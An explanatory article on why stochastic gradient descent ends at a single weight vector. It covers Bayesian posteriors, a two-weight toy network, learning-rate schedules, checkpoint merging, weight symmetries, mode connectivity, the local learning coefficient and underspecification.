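# Stochastic gradient descent and the single weight vector: why training ends at one solution, and what that picture leaves out

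## Loss, weights and probability: the ideas needed

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs on a collection of examples come close to the correct ones. Nearly everyone who trains a network today uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error on random batches of the examples. When training stops, one setting of the weights remains, and people deploy and study that setting as "the model".

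Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the training examples just as well. Explaining why, and why it might matter, requires some vocabulary from optimisation and Bayesian statistics, which describe the same training run in different terms.

### From weights to a function

In the simplest kind of neural network, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A table connecting a layer of H units to a layer of K units holds H × K weights, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) adds these counts across all the tables to get the size of the network. A network that takes 784-pixel images, has one middle layer of 100 units and gives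 10 outputs has 78,400 + 1,000 = 79,400 weights, not counting the offset terms called biases.

The weight vector w lists all the network's weights in a fixed order. If there are d weights, w is a point in d-dimensional space, and training moves that point. d is often large. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) trains a three-layer image classifier with 620,362 weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Those language models have billions of weights or more.

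The architecture, or layout of the layers, stays fixed during training. Given the architecture, each weight vector w determines exactly one function f_w from inputs to outputs. Miani (2026), in the thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, therefore describes an architecture as a map from weight vectors to functions. Some functions have no corresponding weight vector, and different weight vectors can produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in the middle layer, together with all their connections, changes w but not the function the network computes.

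### Empirical and population loss

Training needs a score. For a single example z, which consists of an input and its correct output, the loss ℓ(z, w) measures how far the network with weights w is from the correct output. The empirical loss is the average over the n training examples:

Lₙ(w) = (1/n) [ℓ(z₁, w) + … + ℓ(zₙ, w)]

The population loss L(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data. People want a low population loss, but they can usually compute only the empirical loss, because they have the examples and not the distribution. Hitchcock and colleagues, by contrast, trained their transformer on 16 × 16 grids generated by a rule they had written, so they could draw as many fresh grids as they liked.

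A network's empirical loss can be far lower than its population loss. Arbel and colleagues cite a result that even a simple two-layer network, once it has more weights than there are training examples, can represent any assignment of outputs to the training inputs, including a random one. Such a network could have an empirical loss of practically zero and still do no better than guessing on new inputs. The usual safeguard is a test set of examples kept out of training, whose average loss estimates the population loss. One should not expect the population loss to reach zero, because a sentence often has several reasonable next words and even the best possible predictor will make errors.

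With these definitions the standard picture of training fits in one formula:

ŵ ∈ arg min Lₙ(w)

In words, the trained model ŵ is a weight vector that makes the average loss over the dataset as small as possible. Arbel and colleagues write the formula with an equals sign, which suggests a single minimiser. Miani uses ∈, "is a member of", which means only that the trained model is one of the minimisers, however many there are. Miani's notation is safer for neural networks. Even so, the formula is an idealisation, since real runs usually stop when the loss is low enough or the computing budget runs out, before reaching an exact minimum.

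### The same loss as a probability

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification and for language models, which in effect classify the next word (strictly, the next fragment of text) among all those in a fixed vocabulary. The network gives a probability to each possible answer, and the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right one, as *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

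The logarithm gives the loss a second meaning. If the examples are independent, the probability that the network assigns to all the right answers together is the product of the separate probabilities. Statisticians call this product, taken as a function of w, the likelihood p(D | w), where D stands for the dataset. Minus the logarithm of a product is a sum of minus logarithms, and here that sum is n times the average loss. Hence:

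p(D | w) = exp(−n Lₙ(w))

Squared error is the usual loss when the output is a quantity rather than a category. If we assume Gaussian noise around the network's output, this loss is also a negative log-likelihood, up to a constant and a scale factor.

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by a prior φ(w) and gives the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w)

The prior is the distribution over weight vectors before any data have come in. It is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes large weights improbable. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that no theoretical evidence favours this choice over others, and attribute its popularity to its well-studied mathematics.

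The posterior is the prior with each weight vector's probability raised or lowered according to how well that vector explains the data. The sign ∝ ("is proportional to") leaves out a constant, p(D), which is an integral over all weight vectors and is infeasible to compute for a network of realistic size. But p(D) is the same for every w, so one can compare two weight vectors without it.

The factor n in the exponent turns small differences in average loss into large differences in likelihood. With 1,000 examples, the likelihoods of two weight vectors with average losses of 0.30 and 0.31 differ by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If their losses are equal, the factor is 1 at every n, and only the prior can favor one over the other. Some researchers, including Hitchcock and colleagues, also multiply n by a constant β to scale the influence of the data up or down. The ordinary posterior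 has β = 1.

A point estimate is a single value used in place of a whole distribution. The most common one here is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the weight vector with the highest posterior density. It minimises n Lₙ(w) − log φ(w), which is the training loss plus a penalty. With a Gaussian prior the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which in plain SGD amounts to weight decay. With a flat prior the penalty disappears, and the MAP estimate is simply a minimiser of the empirical loss. Ordinary training is therefore a search for a point estimate of a Bayesian posterior. Arbel and colleagues caution that such an estimate is not in itself Bayesian, because Bayesian inference averages over the posterior rather than keeping only its peak.

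Trained networks are often overconfident, and Arbel and colleagues consider it statistically ill-founded to read their outputs as class probabilities. The derivation still holds, because the likelihood is whatever probability the model assigns to the data, well calibrated or not. But if the model is poor, even a correct posterior over its weights doesn't guarantee good predictions.

An ensemble is a more practical way to keep several weight vectors. It averages the predictions of several networks that have the same architecture and are trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. Each network is a separate point estimate. Nguyen and colleagues treat the networks as samples from the posterior, which is convenient but does not follow from the definition of an ensemble.

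### A model with two weights

The smallest network that shows the problem has two weights, a and b, and computes

f(x) = a b x

The input is a single number, which the network multiplies by b and then by a. It amounts to two layers of one unit each with no nonlinear function between them. The weight vector is the pair (a, b), a point in the plane. Suppose that the correct output always equals the input, so that the target is a line of slope 1, and suppose that the inputs have a mean square of 1. Half the mean squared error is then

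L(a, b) = (ab − 1)² / 2

In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) analyse this loss for chains with any number of weights. They chose it as perhaps the simplest setting in which gradient descent with large steps oscillates as it does in real networks.

The loss is zero exactly when ab = 1. These solutions form a hyperbola with two branches, which includes the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (10, 0.1) and (−1, −1). Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number changes neither the function nor the loss. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this a rescaling symmetry and note that every ReLU network has it for positive factors. The attention layers of transformers have it too. A different target slope would not remove this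 freedom. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) notes that in a chain of any length, every global minimum has the same product of weights, equal to the best slope for the data. The individual weights are otherwise unrestricted.

The data determine only the product ab, so more data cannot determine a and b separately. Assuming noise of unit variance, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−n(ab − 1)²/2), which is constant along the hyperbola ab = 1 for any n. Away from the hyperbola, the likelihood falls towards zero as n grows, so the posterior tightens around the curve but never shrinks to a point.

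A prior distinguishes between points on the curve, though only mildly. With a Gaussian prior of unit variance on each weight, the prior density depends on a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). The posterior density at the first point is therefore about three times that at the second, regardless of the number of examples. The MAP estimate isn't unique either. For n greater than 1, the posterior has two equal peaks, at a = b = √(1 − 1/n) and at the same point with both signs reversed. Both lie slightly inside the hyperbola, because the prior gives smaller weights higher density.

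Something similar happens in networks with more units than the target function needs. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, shows that the contribution of one unit can then be split among several in varying proportions, and that the posterior over the weights does not contract to isolated points even with unlimited data. The Gaussian prior helps less here than on the hyperbola, because such a split can leave the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

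In a large network, two weight vectors can give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on other inputs. The a b x model leaves this out, because a single example with a nonzero input determines the slope, so all its solutions compute the same function.

### What interpretability research studies

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Much of it works with activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept people can recognise, and a circuit as a part of the network that implements a specific algorithmic function. In practice, a circuit is a claim about what certain components compute, and the claim can be wrong. *Can an LLM Actually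 Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) lists a well-known example among the field's results, a circuit in the small language model GPT-2 small that works out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Other researchers study single weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that 12 to 31% of the weights in a sparse transformer, one in which most weights are zero, have a short description of when they matter that holds up on new text. Training data attribution looks for the training examples responsible for a given output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not count it as mechanistic analysis, but it also seeks to explain what a trained model does. Nearly all this work studies one network from one training run. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025)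 remark that the field usually assumes a model's structure can be understood from its one trained weight vector, either by inspecting the weights or by following the computation they produce.

In the a b x model, a researcher who inspects the network at (10, 0.1) finds one weight a hundred times as large as the other, and might well conclude that the large one matters more. At (1, 1) the weights are equal, yet the function is the same. The weights differ only because of where the run happened to stop. Adam and colleagues make the same point about ReLU networks, where the size of an individual weight often means little on its own.

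Why does training end with one weight vector when many would fit the data? Which one does a particular run reach, and what determines that? And what does a researcher miss by studying only that one?

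## How a training run ends with one weight vector

A training program holds one weight vector in memory and replaces it again and again. It begins by drawing the initial weights at random, often from a Gaussian centred on zero. Then it draws a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the batch's average loss rises as each weight increases. The program moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

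w(t+1) = w(t) − e(t) g(t)

Here g(t) is the gradient on batch t, and e(t) is a small positive number called the learning rate or step size. The program repeats this update until a stopping rule ends the run, then saves the current weights.

In the a b x model from the previous section, the gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). Suppose a run starts at (2, 0.1), where the product ab is 0.2, and uses a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient there is (−0.08, −1.6), so the first step moves the weights to (2.008, 0.26), where the product is 0.52. Further steps bring them to about (2.05, 0.49). Every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 has zero loss, but the run ends at only one of them because it keeps and updates a single pair of weights.

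*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in general form as one map applied T times to the initial weights, with some random input at each step. Each application turns one vector into one vector, so the run ends with a single vector whatever the loss surface looks like. The initial weights and the random inputs together determine that final vector. If they are left to chance, the final vector is a random variable, and a training run draws one value of it.

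Most large runs use a variant of SGD called AdamW. It tracks running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to scale the step for that weight. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Strictly, the map acts on both the weights and these averages, but only the weights go into the finished model.

### Where chance enters

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the usual sources of randomness, including the initial weights, the order of the data, random changes to the training examples (such as flipping an image), and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Setting a random seed can make all of these repeatable.

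Arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU) is a less obvious source of variation between runs. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A GPU splits a sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from one execution to the next. No seed controls this order, so Summers and Dinneen could only switch the variation off, which made the operations about 15% slower.

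To measure how much each source of randomness matters, Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times per source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Initial weights, data order, image alterations and GPU arithmetic each gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points. All four together gave 0.26, so any one source is enough to produce nearly all the variation. Independent contributions would have combined to about 0.47, so the effects evidently overlap. This happens because training amplifies very small differences. When Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, test accuracy varied roughly as much as it did with any other source.

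Language models seem to show the same pattern as the image classifier. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the initial weights of a 300-million-weight model vary, 0.0072 when only the data order varies, and 0.0082 when both do. These are rough estimates, with only five runs per condition, but all three are small compared with the loss itself. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares 50 runs of language models with 14 to 410 million weights, also finds highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, apart from some outlier runs.

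Hardware can make training runs differ even when every other source of randomness is fixed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes runs that matched exactly on CPUs under these conditions, while on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps. Software can now remove this variation in at least some cases, though the 2021 paper treats it as unavoidable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that gives bit-for-bit identical results with minimal slowdown. Matching results across different types of GPU is harder. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the settings that force deterministic operations on one GPU architecture do not remove differences between architectures.

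### Why the weights settle

The map explains why a run gives one vector, but not why the vector stops moving much even though every batch gives a somewhat different gradient that changes the weights.

*A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) gives the classical answer. It describes how to find the point x at which an unknown increasing function M(x) reaches a target value, given only noisy measurements of M. One application is finding the dose at which a given fraction of subjects responds, when each trial shows only whether one subject responded. After each measurement, the procedure moves x up or down in proportion to the gap between the target and the measured value. If M is the slope of a loss function and the target is zero, this is SGD with a single weight.

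Textbooks usually state the conditions on the step sizes as

Σ e(t) = ∞ and Σ e(t)² < ∞

Robbins and Monro assumed the second condition directly and the first in a different but equivalent form. Steps of size 1/t satisfy both. The first condition, that the step sizes have an infinite sum, lets the process travel as far as it needs to. Steps of size 1/t² add up to only about 1.64, so a process that starts too far from the solution might never reach it. The second condition, that Σ e(t)² is finite, limits the noise. If each measurement has independent noise of bounded variance, the total variance the noise can add is proportional to Σ e(t)². Because this sum is finite, the variance added by all the steps after time t approaches zero as t grows.

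If the steps do not shrink, the weights can keep fluctuating however long training runs. For example, a single weight w can estimate the mean of a stream of random numbers z with standard deviation σ, using the loss (w − z)²/2, whose gradient is w − z. With a step size of 1/t at update t, w is exactly the average of the numbers so far, and its standard deviation falls as σ/√t. With a constant step size e, each update replaces w by (1 − e)w + e z, and the standard deviation levels off at σ√(e/(2 − e)), which is 0.23σ for e = 0.1 and 0.07σ for e = 0.01.

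Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describe the same behaviour with many weights. SGD with a constant learning rate first heads for an optimum and then bounces around near it, in a cloud whose shape matters for the comparison with a posterior later on. A run that stopped at this stage would still save one vector, but an arbitrary one from the cloud. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the cloud towards a point. (The a b x model is an exception. All its examples agree, so every batch gradient is zero once ab = 1 and the weights come to rest even with a constant step. Language models have no such luck, because text is never fully predictable.)

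Robbins and Monro's theorem assumes a single crossing point, but a neural network's loss has many minima. Mandt and colleagues note that for such functions the classical theory guarantees only reaching a local optimum. Real training runs are also finite, so the theorem's conditions on infinite sums cannot strictly apply to them.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a language model with 120.6 billion weights, gives the model's full learning-rate schedule. The rate rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 200 billion tokens (fragments of text), stays there until 20 trillion tokens, then falls by a factor of 100 over the last 5 trillion. At about 25 million tokens per batch, the run takes roughly a million steps, including about 200,000 for the decay. Engineers call this kind of schedule warmup-stable-decay. The main alternative lowers the rate along a cosine curve, which requires engineers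 to fix the length of the run in advance.

### The river valley

With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the loss improves slowly while the learning rate is constant, stays above what other schedules reach, and then drops sharply during the decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a conjecture that the loss surface resembles a steep-sided valley with a river running along the bottom. In this picture, the loss at any point is the height of the river nearby plus the height above the river. A large learning rate carries the weights downstream quickly, but it also makes them bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. When the rate drops, the bouncing dies down, the weights settle near the river, and the loss falls to reflect the progress made earlier.

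In one test, Wen and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between pairs of checkpoints, which are weight vectors saved during a run. Between checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, the loss dips and rises again, as it would on a line from one hillside to the other. Between checkpoints from the decay phase, it falls steadily. To explain the valley, they suggest that highly predictable tokens, often factual ones, shape the river, and uncertain tokens shape the hillsides. They produced such a landscape in a toy model that predicts each token from the one before.

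This is good evidence that the picture is useful, but the theorems assume that the river is a single curve, with one direction much flatter than all the others. A network with billions of weights probably has many flat directions. Still, *Through the River* (2025) lists several closely related pictures from other groups, who describe basins, ravines and ill-conditioned valleys. The general idea that training bounces quickly across steep directions and moves slowly along flat ones seems more likely to be right than the exact geometry.

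The schedule also allows a run to have more than one end. Engineers can branch off from the constant-rate phase at any point, decay the learning rate to get a finished model, then return to the main branch and continue training. Each branch ends in one weight vector, so a single run can produce several.

### Choosing or building the final vector

People do not always keep the final weights. In early stopping, they measure the loss on held-out examples during the run and keep the checkpoint where that loss is lowest, even if the training loss was still falling.

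Practitioners can also average checkpoints. An exponential moving average gives the most weight to recent checkpoints, while stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes a plain average of checkpoints from late in the run. Both cancel some of the bouncing in the weights. In language-model training, averaging checkpoints is usually called checkpoint merging, and Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *WSM* how closely it resembles learning-rate decay. Each checkpoint is the first one minus all the updates made since. Averaging four successive checkpoints with equal weights gives the first checkpoint minus 3/4 of the first update, 1/2 of the second and 1/4 of the third. Later updates count for less, just as if the learning rate had decayed linearly. Other weightings imitate other decay curves.

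The equivalence is only approximate. Merging rescales updates that the run made at the full learning rate, whereas a run with real decay would have visited different points and computed different gradients there. To compare the two methods, Tian and colleagues took a 16.3-billion-weight model trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and trained it on 400 billion more, once with decay and once with a constant learning rate and merging. The best merged model scored 1.3 points higher than the decayed model on average across their benchmarks.

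NVIDIA's results are more mixed. During the constant-rate phase of Nemotron 3 Super, merged checkpoints beat individual ones by 2 to 4 points on average over 12 benchmarks, though NVIDIA picked the best of three merges each time, which somewhat inflates this gap. The advantage had largely disappeared by the end of the decay. On a smaller model, merging beat short decays of about 500 billion tokens but did not beat decays of 1 trillion or more. Merging therefore looks like a substitute for a short decay that takes less compute, but it is not obviously better than a long one. NVIDIA nevertheless chose a merge of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as its final base model, so no training step produced the model's final weight vector.

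Averaging weight vectors only makes sense when they lie in the same low-loss region. In the a b x model, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Checkpoints from late in a single run usually avoid this problem because they lie in the same region.

### Does training minimise the empirical loss?

The textbook phrase is a fair approximation for a small network. Summers and Dinneen trained their image classifier for 500 passes over the same 50,000 images, but even there, randomly altering the images and using weight decay changed what the training minimised.

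Large language models typically see most of their training data about once. When a batch contains only fresh examples from the data distribution, the current weights depend only on earlier batches, so the expected gradient on the new batch is the gradient of the population loss at those weights. Single-pass training on fresh examples is therefore SGD on the population loss. It resembles Robbins and Monro's original problem, in which each measurement was also new. On a second pass, the weights already depend on the examples in the batch, so the steps follow the empirical loss instead.

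Real pretraining fits this description only roughly. Developers may repeat some high-quality text, and they also change the data distribution during training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on a broad mixture for the first 80% of the tokens and then on mainly high-quality sources, so the run did not minimize a single population loss throughout. The loss also included a term for predicting several tokens ahead and a small one for spreading work evenly across parts of the network. The order of the data matters too. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that data used later in training influence a model's behaviour more, an effect that an average over an unordered dataset cannot express.

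Such a run also doesn't reach a minimum, since the loss would normally keep falling with more tokens and a new schedule. The river-valley theorems assume that the gradient's norm stays above some positive value throughout the region they describe, so that region contains no minimum. It is more accurate to say that pretraining follows noisy estimates of the population gradient for a fixed budget, then lowers the learning rate so that the endpoint has a low loss for the distance travelled.

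Further runs then start from the saved vector. NVIDIA followed pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, and then three stages of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that the model's own outputs score higher. These stages have different objectives from pretraining, so the released vector does not even approximately minimise the pretraining loss.

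### Why people keep only one

A developer could mathematically save many weight vectors and use them together, but the cost is prohibitive. At two bytes per weight, Nemotron 3 Super takes up about 241 gigabytes, so an ensemble of five such networks would need 1.2 terabytes and cost about five times as much to run. NVIDIA's engineers observe that reading weights from memory often accounts for most of the cost when a model of this type has to respond quickly. A merged model avoids the extra expense because it is the same size as any one of its checkpoints.

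A single saved vector also makes results easier to check. Anyone with the file can run the network and study the same function, apart from small differences in arithmetic. NVIDIA released its finished model at three levels of numerical precision, so there are three slightly different vectors under one name. Exact repeatability also helps DeepSeek with debugging, since engineers can rerun training and find the cause of a sudden jump in the loss.

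Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, and researchers often report one run per setting. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from first training on artificial sequences. It reports one run per setting for its main experiments, then repeats one setting with three seeds. The average benefit varied only from 1.7 to 1.9 points, but the estimated effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have given the wrong sign.

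## Many weight vectors fit the data equally well, and they do not all behave alike

A second training run on the same data almost always ends at a different weight vector from the first. The two vectors may still compute exactly the same function, with the weights arranged or scaled differently. They may also lie in one connected region of low loss, where the weights can change a lot without making the predictions worse on average. The difference matters in practice when the two vectors compute different functions but get the same score on the test set, because a developer who looks only at the score can't tell them apart.

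### Rearranged and rescaled copies

The order of the units in a hidden layer doesn't affect the function, because the next layer only adds up their contributions. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹⁶⁶, and two such layers have the square of that number. If the program draws every unit's initial weights from the same distribution, training is equally likely to end at any of the orderings. Unit 17 in one network therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 in another.

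The rescaling symmetry described earlier gives a continuous family of copies. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a unit (and its bias) by a positive number c and dividing all the weights out of it by c leaves the function unchanged. Each of the 512 units has its own c, so the weights can move in 512 independent directions without changing the function. Weight decay mostly removes this freedom, since for each unit one value of c minimizes the sum of the squared weights. It does not remove the different orderings of the units, which all have the same sum of squares.

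Transformers have even more freedom. An attention layer scores pairs of tokens by multiplying a "query" vector by a "key" vector, which it computes from two separate tables of weights. In the basic design, one can multiply the query table by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by multiplying the key table by the transposed inverse. If the vectors have length 64, a single attention head has 64² = 4,096 independent directions in which its weights can change continuously without changing its output.

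### Low-loss paths between solutions

The a b x model seems to support the idea that separate runs end in separate valleys. Its solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches of the hyperbola ab = 1, and any path between them has to cross a point where a = 0, which makes the output zero and the loss 1/2.

But adding one more hidden unit removes the barrier. The function is now (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and we can list the weights as (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂). The following path joins the two solutions in five straight pieces:

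(1, 1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 1, 1) → (−1, 0, 1, 1) → (−1, −1, 1, 0) → (−1, −1, 0, 0)

The loss is zero at every point on this path. The second unit gradually comes to produce the whole output, the first unit's weight a₁ changes sign while it has no effect on the output, and then the first unit produces the output again. The straight line between the same endpoints still passes through the origin, where the loss is 1/2.

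Large networks have many spare units, so one might expect such detours to be common. In 2018 papers, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues each found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks (both cited in Jordan 2023, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*). Researchers call this property mode connectivity. Two networks on such a path can have the same average loss but make errors on different examples, so mode connectivity does not make them interchangeable.

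Some of the barriers on straight lines come from the ordering of units. For example, the solutions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are the same network with its two units swapped. Halfway between them, all four weights are 1/2, the slope is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and the loss is 1/8. Swapping the second network's units back before drawing the line removes the barrier. Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that reordering might remove most barriers between SGD solutions. There are too many orderings to try them all (10¹¹⁶⁶), but Ainsworth and colleagues later developed methods for finding a suitable one, and after reordering they could join some image classifiers by a straight line of low loss. This may not extend to transformers. Their attention layers have the matrix freedom described above, so two transformers can be misaligned in ways that no reordering of units would correct.

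### The local learning coefficient

Counting flat directions gives a rough idea of how much freedom the data leave, but it ignores directions that are almost flat. The local learning coefficient (LLC) takes account of both. Fix a small neighbourhood around a solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight vectors in it whose loss is within ε of the loss at the solution. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε:

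V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) describe in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* as the effective dimension of the trained solution. When the LLC is low, a relatively large share of the nearby weight vectors remains good as the tolerance tightens.

Three small examples show how the exponent works.

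- If the loss is u² + v², the weight vectors with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is (ab − 1)², they form a strip along the hyperbola. Near (1, 1), moving a distance s directly away from the curve changes ab by about √2 s, so the strip is about √(2ε) wide. Its length hardly depends on ε, so λ = 1/2. (The factor of 1/2 in the original loss changes the width but not the exponent.)
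- If the loss along a single direction is u⁴, they form an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

When ε falls by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks 100-fold, the strip 10-fold and the interval only about 3-fold.

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate directions, their contributions to λ add up. A direction in which the loss rises as u² contributes 1/2, one in which it rises as u⁴ contributes 1/4, and one that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ = d/2. A network with flat directions has a lower λ, and 2λ need not be a whole number. In networks of realistic size, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling nearby weights.

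The LLC is different from sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves. A loss of 100u² + 100v² is much sharper than u² + v², and its disc of acceptable weights has 1/100 of the area at every ε, but both losses have λ = 1. Curvature changes the constant in front of ε^λ but not the exponent. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) use this distinction in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* to criticise some older arguments that flat minima generalise well. Those arguments use curvature to measure volume, which doesn't work when some directions have no curvature.

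Lines of solutions can also cross. Suppose the correct output in the a b x model is always zero, so the loss is a²b²/2 and the solutions are the two axes. Moving from the origin along either axis leaves the loss at zero, but moving diagonally raises it. The region of low loss near the origin has an area proportional to √ε log(1/ε), so λ is again 1/2, with an additional logarithm because two lines of solutions meet there. Ji and colleagues' full definition allows for such logarithms.

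### Why neural networks are "singular"

Much of classical statistics assumes a regular model. Murfet and colleagues call a model regular if different weight vectors always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to small changes in the weights. If it is positive definite, a small step in any direction changes the probabilities at first order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

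The a b x model fails both. We have already seen that (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) compute the same function. With unit noise and inputs of mean square 1, the Fisher matrix at a solution is

[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

and its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0. The matrix gives zero sensitivity in the direction (a, −b), which runs along the hyperbola. Murfet and colleagues show that the matrix is likewise degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector of a feedforward ReLU network.

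One casualty is the theorem that the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best weights as data accumulate, which the curved posterior of the a b x model already contradicts. Another is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing models. In the form that Murfet and colleagues use, it scores a model by

n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

where a lower score is better. Its derivation uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian fitted at its peak and divides by a determinant that is zero for a singular model. The statistician Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory of singular models, showed that λ should take the place of d/2.

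The network a b x and the one-weight model c x can represent exactly the same functions. With 10,000 examples, the BIC penalty is 9.2 for the network and 4.6 for the one-weight model, so the criterion favours c x by a factor of about 100. Using λ = 1/2 in place of d/2 for both models makes the penalties equal. For a network with millions of weights, d/2 could overstate the penalty enormously, and Murfet and colleagues see this as a reason why networks can do well despite having so many weights.

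In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet tells Filan that ReLU rescaling would be a boring technicality if it were the only freedom in the weights, since it is present throughout weight space. He cares more that different solutions can have different amounts of freedom. He stresses that the theory is about Bayesian learning, and that applying its predictions to SGD is not a rigorous step. The standard results also assume that some weight vector reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is hard to believe of any language model.

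### Equal scores, different functions

Weight vectors that fit the data equally well can compute different functions, as a slightly different toy model shows. Let f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example and the correct output is their common value. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. They also get a perfect score on a test set of any size from the same source. But on the input (1, 0), the output is w₁, which can be any number.

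The initial weights determine which solution SGD reaches here. Both weights always have the same gradient, so plain SGD never changes the difference between them. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), while one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). On the input (1, 0), the first network outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0.2.

The training data and procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate predictors results, a problem that D'Amour and colleagues made widely known as underspecification. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites D'Amour and colleagues' 2022 paper for the finding that runs differing only in the seed can have nearly the same overall accuracy but differ in their individual predictions and measured biases.

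### How much of the variation is noise

Differences in test accuracy between runs are weaker evidence of underspecification than they look. A test set is finite, so a network can score above average because it happens to get a few of those images right. Jordan tested this by training a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. After the full 64 passes over the data, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.149 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

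Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds gave better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Errors on individual images were also almost independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

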